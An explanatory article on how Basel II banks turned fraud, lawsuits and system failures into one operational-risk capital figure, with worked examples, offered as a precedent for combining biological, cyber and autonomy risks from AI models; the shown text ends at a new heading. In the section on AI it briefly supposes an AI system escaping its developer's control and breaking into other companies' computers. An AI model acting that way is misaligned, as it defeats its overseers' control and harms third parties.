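# Combining unlike risks into one figure: bank operational-risk capital as a precedent for AI

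## Bank capital for operational risk and why it is compared with AI

Operational risk is the risk that a bank loses money because something goes wrong in running it, such as a trader hiding a bad position, a payment system failing, a court ordering compensation for customers, or a flood wrecking an office. Since the mid-2000s, international rules have required banks to hold capital against such losses. The first version of those rules allowed a large bank, with its supervisor's approval, to build a statistical model that combined fraud, lawsuits, system failures and other unlike losses into one capital figure. Supervisors later replaced that option with a standard formula.

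The governance of advanced AI faces a similar problem. Specialists separately assess the danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, the danger that it will help with hacking, and the danger that it will escape human control. Anyone who wants to set a single limit on a model's total risk, or a single price for it, has to combine those assessments.

### What bank capital does

A bank funds its loans and other assets from two sources. It borrows most of the money, largely from depositors, and must repay it. The rest is its capital, chiefly what shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. In *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, Farag, Harland and Nixon warn against picturing capital as cash that a bank "holds" or sets aside, because capital is a source of funding and the bank has already put the money to use. Yet the Bank of England's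 page for the general public, *What is capital?*, still speaks of making banks "set aside" a percentage of their assets.

Unlike deposits, capital does not have to be repaid, so it can absorb losses. As an illustration, suppose a bank has £100 of loans, funded by £92 of deposits and £8 of capital. If £5 of the loans go bad, capital falls to £3 and the bank can still pay every depositor. If £10 go bad, the bank is insolvent because it owes £92 and has only £90.

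A bank's capital absorbs losses beyond those it expects. The bank can recover expected losses through its prices. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to default needs to charge just over 5% interest to break even. Left to themselves, banks would probably operate with too little capital, because lenders who expect the government to step in during a crisis have less reason to charge a risky bank more. Taxpayers then bear part of the cost when a bank fails, which is the main argument for a legal minimum.

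The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international version of that minimum. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten countries founded it in 1974, and according to the Bundesbank's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, its members are now central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, the committee's decisions have no legal force, but members promise to write its standards into their own rules and may go further than the standards require.

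Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's total capital must be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a measure of the bank's total risk. This measure adds together three unlike risks. Credit risk is the risk that borrowers fail to repay, and market risk is the risk that the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and the like move against the bank. The third is operational risk, for which the bank first calculates a capital requirement in money, then multiplies it by 12.5, which is 1 divided by 8%. An operational-risk requirement of £100 million (again illustrative) therefore adds £1.25 billion to risk-weighted assets, and 8% of £1.25 billion is £100 million.

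Banks take credit and market risk on purpose because they earn a return for it. Operational risk has only a downside, as Shevchenko and Peters (2013) point out in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*. A bank that skimps on controls saves money, but nobody pays it for being exposed to a dishonest employee. Operational exposure is also harder to measure. A lender can hardly lose much more than the face value of a loan, but a fraud or lawsuit has no face value, so the size of the exposure is unclear before the loss occurs.

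### Barings

The collapse of Barings in February 1995 brought the idea into common use. Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. Nick Leeson, who ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore, had permission to exploit price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, a business that management in London thought nearly riskless. He also controlled the back office, the department that processes trades, so he could falsify the records of his own trades. He took large unauthorised positions in Japanese share and bond futures and hid the losses in secret accounts.

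Barings' losses were more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million when the bank collapsed, according to the British finance minister's report of the official inquiry's findings in Hansard (1995). Closing out the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), against group capital of about £350 million. On those figures, Barings might have survived if the losses had been discovered at the end of 1994, but not eight weeks later.

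The inquiry blamed the bank's controls for Leeson's losses, though they could also be called market losses because markets moved against him. Internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Barings take the back office away from him, but it had not done so. The London office kept sending funds to Singapore without questioning the amounts, until the total reached twice the group's capital. The inquiry drew five lessons for bank managers, including segregating duties and acting on audit findings, and none was to hold more capital. A capital requirement limits the damage after controls have failed, but does little by itself to stop a trader like Leeson.

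*Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) traces the popularity of the term "operational risk" to this episode, because the industry could not classify the loss as either credit or market risk. For a while the term meant any risk that was neither of those two. A category defined this way is hard to measure because nobody can list what belongs in it.

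### The definition

Basel II, the set of capital rules that the Committee published in 2004, replaced the leftover category with a list of causes. It defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed or inadequate internal processes, people and systems, or from external events (text reproduced in Better Regulation's *V. Operational Risk*). The definition covers legal risk, including fines, penalties and punitive damages from supervisors' actions, and private settlements. It excludes strategic risk, such as a bad decision to enter a market, and reputational risk, the harm from losing the public's trust. If a bank is fined for mis-selling a product, the fine counts as an operational loss, but the business it loses when customers leave does not. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application*, the chapter now in force, uses the same wording.

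A loss can have several causes, so the rules also needed a way to classify borderline losses. Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a loss that involved both an operational failure and a market movement counted as operational, as a loss like the one at Barings would have. Loan losses made worse by an operational failure stayed under credit risk if banks had traditionally recorded them as credit losses. This split was meant to stop banks from holding capital twice for one event, and does not follow from the nature of the losses.

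### Basel II's three options

Basel II gave banks three ways to calculate a capital requirement for operational risk. The simplest, the Basel Committee's *Basic indicator approach*, set the requirement at 15% of average annual gross income over the previous three years, excluding any year in which gross income was zero or negative. Gross income means net interest income plus net non-interest income, before deducting operating expenses and provisions for bad debts. For example, a bank with gross income of €400 million, minus €100 million and €600 million would average the two positive years and need 15% of €500 million, or €75 million.

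Gross income is a rough proxy for the volume of business, which is itself a rough proxy for the chances of something going wrong. The second option made this slightly more precise by splitting the bank into eight business lines, each with its own percentage. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* set 18% for corporate finance, for trading and sales, and for payment and settlement; 15% for commercial banking and for agency services such as custody; and 12% for retail banking, asset management and retail brokerage. Here is one year's calculation for an invented bank with three lines.

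| Business line | Gross income, € million (illustrative) | Weight | Requirement, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail banking | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |
| Commercial banking | 500 | 15% | 75 |
| Trading and sales | 500 | 18% | 90 |
| Whole bank | 2,000 | | 285 |

The flat 15% would have produced €300 million for the same year. The actual requirement was the three-year average of such totals.

So Basel II could already combine unlike activities into one figure without any statistical model. It multiplied each line's income by a fixed weight and added up the results. The weights stood for the typical relationship between income and losses across the whole industry, and a bank's own record of losses did not change them. Two banks with the same income in the same lines had the same requirement, even if one had sound controls and the other had a Leeson. (To use the method at all, a bank did have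 to satisfy its supervisor that it managed operational risk competently.)

Within a year, negative income in one line could also offset the requirement from the others without limit, unless the national supervisor chose to be stricter. If the invented bank's trading desk had earned minus €200 million, that year's total would have been €159 million, less than if the bank had no trading desk. This is odd, because it is hard to see how negative trading income would make fraud or system failure less likely.

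Barings's loss of £927 million shows how far an income-based requirement can fall short of a single extreme loss. Even at the highest weight, 18%, a bank would need gross income of more than £5 billion a year for its requirement to match that loss. Barings's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, and that figure was false. This is a harsh test, since no capital rule aims to cover every possible loss at every bank.

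The third option was the advanced measurement approach (AMA), under which a bank's own approved model determined its capital requirement. The Basel Committee did not prescribe a method, saying that methods were still developing, but it required a level of caution comparable to a 99.9% confidence level over one year. Most AMA banks met this standard by calculating 99.9% value-at-risk from estimates of how often each kind of loss occurs and how large it is.

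The 99.9% value-at-risk is the smallest amount that a bank's total loss over the coming year has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding. If every possible outcome for the year were ranked from the smallest total loss to the largest, with a probability for each, value-at-risk would mark where the worst 0.1% begins. People often call this a one-in-a-thousand-year loss, which is fair shorthand, but the figure describes only next year. It doesn't imply that the bank has a thousand years of records or that conditions will stay the same for that long. Value-at-risk also doesn't measure how far losses could exceed it. If the figure is €2 billion (illustrative), the loss in one of the worst 0.1% of outcomes could be €2.1 billion or €20 billion, and value-at-risk would be the same.

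Basel II encouraged banks to move from the simple options to the model-based AMA as their systems improved. Banks also had a financial incentive to move. Shevchenko and Peters report that the AMA was generally expected to require less capital than the business-line method, though some regulators capped the reduction, for instance at 25%. At the major Australian banks in 2012, operational-risk capital was between 1.8 and 2.5 billion Australian dollars, or 8–10% of total capital.

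### From Basel II to the present formula

The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2006) compiled the 2004 framework and related papers into one text. Shevchenko and Peters write that by 2013 major banks in most parts of the world had approval for their own models, although specialists were still arguing about the methods.

The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2014), a consultation paper published that October, first proposed replacing both simple options and using a new measure of business volume, the business indicator, instead of gross income. The Committee had noticed that operational losses became more frequent and more severe during and after the financial crisis, while requirements under the simple options stayed flat or fell. In March 2016 it proposed a single formula for every bank, the standardised measurement approach (the 2016 proposal, or SMA). This would abolish the models too,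 partly because their results were hard to compare between banks. Peters and colleagues opposed the change and argued for standardising the models instead.

The Committee settled the final version, the 2017 formula, in December 2017. It replaced every operational-risk method in Basel II and, after a postponement in 2020, took effect in the international framework on 1 January 2023. The standards have no legal force, so national dates vary. Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI (2023), requires the formula for systemically important banks and for certain smaller institutions with more than $1.5 billion of adjusted annual gross income. In South Africa, compliance became effectively compulsory by July 2025, according to BLSA's *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025), an entry in a business association's reform tracker.

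### The question for AI

The Basel Committee did not design any of these methods for AI models, so applying them to AI is an inference from one field to another. The comparison covers three AI risks. Biological risk is the risk that an AI system helps someone create or use a biological agent to cause serious harm. Cyber risk is the risk of serious harm when an AI system helps a user attack computer systems or carries out the attack for them. Autonomy risk is the risk of serious harm from an AI system acting outside its developers' or users' control. Laws and developers' own policies define these risks in more detail, and their definitions do not always match.

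Separate assessments are enough for some decisions. For example, a developer can set a limit for each risk and hold back any model that exceeds one of them. But a regulator that wants a ceiling on total risk, or an insurer that wants to quote one premium, has to combine the risks. If one model looks worse on biology and another looks worse on hacking, someone has to decide how much of the first danger equals how much of the second before saying which model is riskier overall. Basel II's weights of 12% and 18% were a decision of that kind, but an easier one, because income and losses were both measured in money. AI models have no obvious equivalent of gross income. A bank's losses also fall first on its shareholders, whereas much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people with no connection to the developer.

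As with banks' operational risks, some AI incidents could fit more than one category. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and broke into other companies' computers, the incident would be both an autonomy failure and a cyber attack, and simply adding the two assessments could count it twice.

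## How each kind of loss was turned into a capital figure

Banks also have incidents that fit more than one category. Basel II dealt with this by giving each operational loss two labels, one for the part of the bank that suffered it and one for the kind of event. A bank using the AMA recorded the amount of money lost under those two labels, and used the records to help estimate how much it could lose under each pair of labels in a very bad year.

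### The 56 cells

The labels come from Annexes 8 and 9 of the Basel Committee's 2006 text of Basel II. Annex 8 lists the same eight business lines as the standardised approach, from corporate finance to retail brokerage, and Annex 9 lists seven event types.

| Event type | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud, theft or deliberate rule-breaking that involves at least one insider | Unreported trades, embezzlement, bribes |
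| External fraud | Fraud or theft by outsiders | Robbery, forgery, hacking damage |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law, and injury claims | Discrimination, a customer's fall in a branch |
| Clients, products and business practices | Failures in duties to clients, and faults in a product's design | Aggressive sales, breach of privacy |
| Damage to physical assets | Disasters and attacks | Floods, vandalism, terrorism |
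| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdowns of equipment or services | Software faults, power cuts |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Mistakes in processing, and disputes with suppliers and trading partners | Data-entry errors, missed deadlines |

The eight business lines and seven loss types make a grid of 56 cells. Leeson's hidden trades belong under internal fraud in trading and sales, and a forged cheque cashed at a branch belongs under external fraud in retail banking.

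Similar events can fall into different categories. An employee who trades on inside information for personal profit commits internal fraud, but if the trade is for the bank's own account, any loss falls under clients, products and business practices. Hacking damage to a computer system is external fraud, while a crash caused by faulty software is a system failure. The definition of the clients category covers unintentional or negligent failures and product design, yet its examples include market manipulation and money laundering, which are usually deliberate.

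The Basel Committee wanted every activity to belong to exactly one business line, with support functions such as IT assigned to the line they supported. A single event could still cause losses in several lines. The Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)*, which surveyed 42 AMA banks in 2008, found that 36% of them divided such a loss proportionally among the affected lines, while 33% assigned all of it to the line that lost the most. Dividing a loss can make a bank's losses look more frequent and less severe than they were. For example, a bank that split one €9 million loss equally among three lines would record three losses of €3 million. The Committee accepted dividing losses only if banks recombined the pieces before calculating capital.

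Banks did not have to model all 56 cells. They could use their own categories, provided they could translate their records into the standard grid when a supervisor asked. Some sorted losses by cause or by type of client. One practical reason to merge cells is that many were nearly empty. The survey counted about 20,900 losses a year of €20,000 or more across the AMA banks, including 4,602 from external fraud in retail banking. Fourteen of the 56 cells had fewer than ten such losses a year across all the banks.

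### What counted as the loss

Suppose thieves break into a bank's computers, copy customers' card details and use them to buy things. The loss belongs under external fraud in retail banking, which includes card services. The next task is to put an amount on it.

Basel II required banks to record "gross loss amounts" and recoveries but defined neither term, and banks' practices diverged. The Basel Committee supplied definitions in guidelines of June 2011, which the South African Reserve Bank's *Application Process to Adopt the Advanced Measurement Approach* (2015) reproduces as a checklist for banks. Gross loss is the loss before any recovery. It includes direct charges against the bank's income, repair or replacement costs, external expenses directly linked to the event (such as legal fees), and provisions (accounting charges for a probable future cost). It excludes routine maintenance, insurance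 premiums and improvements the bank makes after the event. The draft that the Committee published in December 2010 also counted internal expenses directly linked to the event, but the final wording mentions only external ones.

Here is how those definitions apply to the card theft.

| Consequence of the theft | € million (illustrative) | Part of gross loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds that the bank must pay to customers | 6.0 | Yes |
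| Replacement cards | 1.0 | Yes |
| Outside lawyers and investigators | 0.5 | Yes |
| Better security systems afterwards | 2.0 | No |
| Income lost as customers leave | 4.0 | No |
| Customers' costs that the bank does not refund | 3.0 | No |

The gross loss is €7.5 million. If an insurer later pays the bank €3 million (again illustrative), the net loss is €4.5 million. Of the banks in the 2008 survey, 43% deducted every recovery except insurance from the losses they put into their models, 29% deducted nothing and 14% deducted all recoveries, including insurance. Under the 2010 draft, banks were not to deduct insurance payments from these losses. Basel II already let banks use insurance to reduce their capital requirement by up to 20%, and supervisors could hardly enforce that limit if the loss data already included an unknown amount of insurance.

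A bank may not have to count a loss that it quickly recovers in full. If it sends money to the wrong account and soon gets all of it back, for example, the guidelines let it treat the event as a near miss.

Banks also ignored losses below a threshold. Basel II gave €10,000 as an example, and 64% of the surveyed banks set a lower figure. The 2010 draft warned that supervisors would not accept €10,000 from a bank that had done no analysis of its own. The threshold applied to the total loss from an event. In one of the draft's hypothetical cases, a natural disaster costs three branches €8,000 each. No branch reports its damage because each amount is below the bank's €10,000 threshold, so the bank's model omits a loss of €24,000.

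This case follows a general rule that losses with a common cause count as one loss, unless the bank models the connection between them in some other way. The card theft is therefore one loss of €7.5 million, however many customers it affects. The draft also gave the example of a bank treating several frauds by the same person in the same business line as a single loss. Under that approach, Barings would have recorded all the losses Leeson hid as one entry.

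Lawsuits were harder to handle because years can pass between the event and the payment. In another invented example from the draft, investors sue a bank for €5 billion in May 2006, and the bank's lawyers think the claim has no merit. In November 2008, after reviewing internal documents, the lawyers recommend settling for €1 billion, and the bank makes a provision of that amount. Two years later it settles for €2 billion.

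The Committee wanted the bank to enter the €1 billion in its model no later than the date of the provision, and to revise the amount as negotiations went on. Before that date, the bank was to treat the lawsuit as a scenario, a hypothetical loss that experts assess by judgement. In 2008, banks differed in when they entered legal losses in their models. Of those surveyed, 17% used the date of discovery, 26% the date of the provision and 12% the date of settlement. In the draft's example, a bank that waited for the settlement would have left out a €1 billion loss for two years, although it already considered the loss probable.

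Banks objected that opponents in court might obtain these records and demand more money. The Committee was not convinced, because many banks already used information on legal cases in their models without revealing anything confidential.

Some operational failures were left out of the operational-risk capital calculation because the resulting losses had traditionally been treated as credit risk. For example, an employee might forget to register the bank's claim on a building that secures a loan, and the borrower might then default. Annex 9 lists "collateral management failure" under execution, delivery and process management, but this loss stayed under credit risk. The Basel Committee still required the bank to flag it in its operational-risk database for the benefit of its managers.

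### What the money measure left out

The bank's gross loss in the card-theft example excludes the €4 million of lost income because the guidance treated forgone revenue as useful for managing risk but not required for the capital calculation. Refunds and legal fees can be checked in the accounts, while the business a bank would have won without the theft is hard to verify. Still, a bank could lose more from customers leaving than from compensating them, and the recorded loss would not reflect this.

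The calculation also excluded near misses. The draft's example is a computer failure in a trading room just outside trading hours. The same failure an hour earlier might have cost millions, but the recorded loss is zero. Operational errors that happened to make money were excluded too. A trader who broke every limit and made a profit would have added nothing to the bank's loss data, even though the controls had failed as badly as if the trades had lost money.

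The measure also left out harm to other people unless the bank had to pay for it. Annex 9 lists theft of information as an external fraud only where it causes a monetary loss. If criminals copy customers' records and the bank incurs no cost, such as a refund, fine or settlement, it has no operational loss to record, however much distress or expense its customers suffer. The same misconduct could therefore produce a larger recorded loss in a country where courts award more compensation.

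This suited the rules' purpose, because harm that the bank never pays for does not use up capital. The resulting figure measures a threat to the bank's solvency rather than the total damage that the bank's failures do.

### The loss distribution approach

Once a bank had assigned an amount and a cell to each loss, it could estimate how much each cell might lose in the coming year. The loss distribution approach does this by separately modelling the number of losses and the size of each, a technique insurers already used.

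The US data that Shevchenko and Peters reproduce show why the separation is useful. Twenty-three banks reported their losses to US regulators in 2004. At an annual rate, they had about 18,400 losses of $10,000 or more, totalling $8.6 billion. External fraud in retail banking produced 34% of these losses but less than 3% of the money, an average of about $38,000 each. The clients, products and business practices category produced 9% of the losses and 80% of the money. Most of that money came from about 73 losses a year, averaging about $79 million each, that the banks had put under "other" instead of one of the eight business lines. Ranking these groups of losses by number would give nearly the opposite order from ranking them by cost.

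For a single cell, let N be the number of losses next year and X the size of a loss. Banks usually assumed that N follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate, λ. The probability of exactly k losses is

P(N = k) = λᵏ exp(−λ) / k!

If λ is 10, there is a 12.5% chance of exactly 10 losses in the year, a 92% chance of between 5 and 15, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of none.

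The bank then chose a severity distribution, a curve that assigns a probability to every possible size of loss. The total for the year, Z, is the sum of N separate draws from it:

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

In some years N is small and every draw is small, while in others one draw is very large. The distribution of Z covers all these possibilities, and the capital figure is its 99.9% value-at-risk.

Several independence assumptions simplify the calculation. Under the Poisson distribution, one event does not make another more likely. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, state the usual assumption about severity, which is that all losses in a cell come from the same distribution and the size of one does not affect the size of the next. According to Peters and colleagues, banks typically also assumed that the number of losses in a cell is independent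 of their size.

It is easy to think of exceptions. A court judgment for one group of customers can encourage others to sue, and a breakdown in controls can lead to frauds that are both more numerous and larger. If bad years tend to bring more losses and bigger ones, a model that treats number and size as independent will understate how bad those years can be. Counting losses with a common cause as one removes the most obvious links, but ten separate lawsuits over similar products might still count as ten independent draws. Some banks replaced the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which lets the number of losses vary more from year to year. This makes the count more realistic without connecting it to the size of the losses. (Links between different cells are a separate problem, which arises when a bank adds the cells together.)

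The distribution of Z has no simple exact formula with the severity curves that banks normally used, so they commonly simulated it. To simulate one year, the computer draws the number of losses from the Poisson distribution, draws a size for each loss from the severity distribution and adds up the sizes. One year might have eight losses totalling €6 million, and the next might have 12 totalling €300 million because a single loss came to €280 million (illustrative figures). The computer repeats this perhaps a million times and ranks the totals. With a million simulated years, the 99.9% value-at-risk is the total that only the worst 1,000 years exceed.

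By default, the Basel Committee's AMA rules required capital for this whole amount, including the loss the bank expected in an average year. A bank could subtract the expected loss if it convinced its supervisor that it had already accounted for that loss, for instance through provisions.

### The single-loss approximation

Peters and colleagues give an example with illustrative numbers that is simple enough to check by hand. A cell has an average of ten losses a year (λ = 10). The loss sizes in euros follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a mean of μ = 12 and a standard deviation of σ = 2.5.

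With these settings the median loss is exp(12), or about €163,000. The mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), or about €3.7 million, because a few huge losses pull it up. Roughly 89% of losses are smaller than the mean. At ten losses a year, the expected annual total is €37 million. The €7.5 million card theft would be a large loss in such a cell but not an exceptional one, since about 6% of losses would be bigger, or one every 19 months on average.

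The reporting threshold has little effect on the total here. About 13% of losses would be below €10,000, but together they would account for only about €5,500 of the €37 million.

Peters and colleagues use the single-loss approximation to find the 99.9% value-at-risk without a simulation. The approximation works because, when severity has a heavy tail, an extremely bad year is almost always the result of one enormous loss rather than several fairly large ones.

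With ten losses a year, the chance that at least one exceeds some very high amount is about ten times the chance that any particular loss does. To keep the chance for the whole year at 0.1%, the amount must therefore be so high that each loss has only a 0.01% chance of exceeding it. This is the 99.99% point of the severity distribution. The approximation takes the loss at that point and adds the average annual total to allow for everything else that goes wrong in the year:

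capital ≈ exp(μ + σΦ⁻¹(1 − 0.001/λ)) + λexp(μ + σ²/2)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9999) is 3.719, because 99.99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 3.719 standard deviations above the mean.

| Step | Result (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Chance that each loss may exceed the limit: 0.001/10 | 0.0001 |
| Position on the bell curve: Φ⁻¹(0.9999) | 3.719 |
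| Logarithm of the large loss: 12 + 2.5 × 3.719 | 21.298 |
| Large loss: exp(21.298) | €1,776 million |
| Average annual total: 10 × exp(15.125) | €37 million |
| Capital | €1,813 million |

The resulting capital figure is about €1.81 billion, and the one large loss accounts for 98% of it. That loss is nearly 11,000 times the median. The capital figure is 49 times the cell's average annual loss and would add about €22.7 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets.

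Peters and colleagues simulated the losses and got €1.87 billion, about 3% more than the approximation. Random error in the simulation could explain the gap, so it does not necessarily mean that the approximation is too low. By the formula that Shevchenko and Peters give for the error in an estimated quantile, even a million simulated years would leave a standard error of about 2% in this example. Peters and colleagues also simulated a bank with the same pattern of large losses plus 990 small ones a year, and reported a value-at-risk of €1.84 billion. Extra losses can only raise the true figure, so random error is the likely reason that this estimate was lower than the first.

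The approximation is valid only for heavy-tailed severity. According to Horbenko and colleagues, who credit the result to Böcker and Klüppelberg (2005), the chance that the sum of several losses exceeds a very high amount must be close to the number of losses times the chance that a single loss exceeds it. They say that all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use meet this condition. Their version of the formula omits the average annual total, which would change the answer here by only 2%.

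The condition fails for the 990 small losses. In the simulation they average €100,000 each and have a thin tail, so extremely large values practically never occur. They cost the bank €99 million in an average year, nearly three times as much as the ten heavy-tailed losses. Approximating their total with a bell curve gives a 99.9% value-at-risk of about €113 million, only 14% above the average annual cost, because with almost a thousand losses a year the larger and smaller ones largely cancel out. The formula of Horbenko and colleagues would give about €1.4 million, a tiny fraction of the average annual cost, because no single loss dominates the total.

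Most of the money a bank loses could therefore come from one cell while another cell requires most of its capital. For the heavy-tailed cell, the capital figure depends on the loss size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. At ten losses a year, a bank would need about 1,000 years to record 10,000 losses, so the €1.78 billion has to come from the upper end of the lognormal curve, where small changes in σ have a large effect on the figure.

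## How banks estimated losses too rare to appear in their records

Basel II required a bank to base its capital calculation on at least five years of its own loss records, or three years when it first adopted the AMA. In the example from Peters and colleagues, a cell with ten losses a year would have had about 50 losses in five years.

There is about a 0.5% chance that any of those 50 losses exceeds the one-in-10,000 size that determines capital. The largest would typically be around €40 million (all figures for this cell are illustrative). From that loss and 49 smaller ones, the bank had to judge whether it needed capital for a loss of €1.78 billion, 44 times as large.

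### How a small error in σ changes capital

In principle, a bank could avoid extrapolating by collecting enough losses to observe the extreme ones directly. Shevchenko and Peters calculate that a bank whose losses followed a lognormal distribution with σ = 2 would need about 141,000 of them to estimate the 99.9th percentile of the severity distribution to within 10%, counting two standard errors as the margin. With 1,000 losses, the margin is 118% of the amount being estimated.

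Estimating the 99.99% point, which the example cell requires, takes about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records. Even the largest industry databases hold fewer losses than that. Shevchenko and Peters conclude that banks have to assume a particular curve and extend it well beyond the data. They recommend a 2009 paper by Cope and colleagues on the same problem.

Once a bank assumes a lognormal curve, it has only μ and σ left to estimate. Fifty losses are enough to do this fairly well by ordinary standards. The standard error of the σ estimate is roughly σ/√(2n), where n is the number of losses, so with 50 losses and a true σ of 2.5 it is about 0.25. The table shows how the example changes if the bank's estimate of σ is one standard error too low or too high.

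| Estimate of σ | Median loss | Average annual total | Capital (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | €163,000 | €20 million | €0.72 billion |
| 2.50 | €163,000 | €37 million | €1.81 billion |
| 2.75 | €163,000 | €71 million | €4.57 billion |

The highest capital figure is more than six times the lowest, and the estimate of σ would fall outside this range about a third of the time. Loss frequency affects capital much less. With σ at 2.5, doubling the frequency to 20 losses a year raises capital to €2.80 billion, while increasing σ by 10% instead raises it to €4.57 billion.

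A bank would struggle to notice the difference in its ordinary results. When Peters and colleagues added 990 small losses a year to their simulated bank, raising σ from 2.5 to 2.8 increased the average annual loss by a third, from €136 million to €181 million. The 99.9% value-at-risk nearly tripled, from €1.84 billion to €5.46 billion.

These calculations also assume that the lognormal curve is right. The standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from sampling just 50 losses. It does not account for the possibility that losses above €40 million follow a different pattern from smaller ones.

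### The four inputs

An AMA bank's own records contained too little data to estimate rare losses, so Basel II required it to use four kinds of information: internal losses, external losses, scenario analysis, and factors describing its business environment and internal controls.

Internal losses have the advantage that they come from the bank whose risk is being estimated. Peters and colleagues report that most banks kept losses older than five years, which gave them more data but from a time when the bank may have been run differently. The largest entries were often the least certain. Most lawsuits arising from the 2007–08 financial crisis were not settled until 2012 or 2013. A bank might record a $1 billion provision for a case, then have to delete it months later because a judge had ruled in the bank's favour.

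Data on external losses came from two kinds of database. Members of ORX, a consortium of banks, pooled their losses above €20,000, while commercial vendors compiled losses from news reports and regulators' announcements. One commercial database, Algo OpData, covered losses above $1 million, and Horbenko and colleagues counted 5,462 losses from 2,431 financial institutions in it as of July 2010. Large losses are more likely to reach the news, so public databases contain a disproportionate share of them. Shevchenko and Peters note that data from collapsed companies are typically missing, which removes some of the worst cases, but there is no reason to expect this bias to cancel the first.

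A bank then had to estimate how large another bank's loss would have been at its own size. Suppose a bank ten times its size loses €100 million in a fraud. If losses grow in proportion to size, the equivalent loss is €10 million. If they grow with the square root of size, it is €32 million, and if a dishonest trader can do as much damage at a small bank as at a large one, it is still €100 million. Basel II required external data to include the scale of the business where the loss occurred, but that doesn't show which of these assumptions is right. Horbenko and colleagues add that it is far from clear in advance whether one bank's loss could happen at another at all. For example, a bank with no futures desk could not have a loss like the one Nick Leeson caused at Barings.

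In scenario analysis, a bank asked experienced managers and risk specialists, often in workshops, about severe losses that had not happened yet. Many managers know little probability theory, so the wording of the questions mattered. According to Shevchenko and Peters, the few published studies suggest that experts understand questions about how often a loss above some amount would occur.

A bank can convert an answer to such a question directly into a value of σ. In the same cell, with ten losses a year and a median loss of €163,000, an expert might expect a loss of €100 million or more once every 20 years. That is one loss in 200, so the lognormal curve has σ = 2.49 and capital is about €1.8 billion. If the expert instead expects one every ten years, σ is 2.76 and capital is about €4.7 billion (all figures are illustrative). Few people have worked anywhere long enough to know whether such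 a loss happens every ten years or every 20.

The last input was meant to make the figure respond to changes in the bank before losses appeared. Banks tracked indicators such as system downtime and failed tests of important controls, reasoning that large losses are less likely where controls work. The auditors' warning about Leeson's control of the back office would have been an obvious indicator to include. But a bank with 50 losses cannot measure how much a failed control test raises the chance of a billion-euro loss. Shevchenko and Peters write that, in practice, banks often scaled their loss data to reflect these indicators. For example, multiplying every loss by 1.2 after a bad audit would raise capital by 20%, but the bank would have to choose the 1.2 by judgement.

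### Combining the inputs

The simplest way to combine the sources was to weight them. A bank could fit one severity curve to its own losses, another to external losses and a third to its scenarios, then mix the curves using weights chosen by experts. This method is less moderate than it looks, because it works differently for extreme losses than for ordinary ones.

Suppose the bank's internal curve gives a loss a one-in-100,000 chance of exceeding €1 billion, while the external curve gives it one in 1,000 (illustrative). With 90% of the weight on the internal curve and 10% on the external one, the combined probability is

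0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

or about one in 9,200. The external curve has a tenth of the weight but supplies 92% of the probability. Raising its weight to 20% nearly doubles the chance of a billion-euro loss. For the losses that determine capital, the source with the heaviest tail dominates, and the weight on it matters almost as much as the data behind it.

Bayesian methods are more systematic. The bank starts with a prior, a range of plausible values for an unknown number with a probability for each, and updates it as losses occur. In an example from Shevchenko and Peters, an expert expects 0.5 losses a year in some cell and thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. They represent this with a gamma distribution, which has the convenient property that the opinion counts as if the bank had already observed 3.4 losses in 6.8 years. The updated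 estimate is then

losses per year = (3.4 + losses observed) / (6.8 + years observed)

After one year without a loss, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.44, and after a second to 0.39. An estimate from the bank's records alone would be zero, which is hard to believe after only two years. As more years pass, the records affect the estimate more than the opinion does. Shevchenko and Peters simulated a bank with a true rate of 0.6 that happened to have no losses in its first four years. After about 12 years, both the Bayesian estimate and the simple average of past losses were close to 0.6.

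Shevchenko and Peters also show how to combine three sources. In their example, industry data suggest 0.5 losses a year and the bank's expert says 0.7. The combined estimate stays closer to the true rate of 0.6 than the other estimates do, particularly in the early years. The example favors the method because the true rate is exactly halfway between those two figures. But Shevchenko and Peters report that in simulations with few observations, the method still did better when the expert's estimate was fairly far off in either direction.

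The method assumes that experts are right on average and form their opinions without looking at the loss data that the bank will also enter. It can set the weight given to their opinions by how closely they agree, which is reasonable if they reached their views separately. But if five managers in a workshop persuade each other to give the same figure, the formula still gives them more weight for agreeing. Adding more experts from the same bank would not remove a bias they all share. Shevchenko and Peters say that only the regulator, which sees the whole market, might recognise such a bias.

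The bigger limitation is that these examples estimate frequency, while capital depends far more on σ. Shevchenko and Peters's severity example treats μ as unknown but σ as known, which keeps the mathematics simple. Numerical methods can produce a Bayesian estimate of σ, but Shevchenko and Peters write that banks often used an ad hoc value, usually based on expert opinion alone.

### Tails with no average

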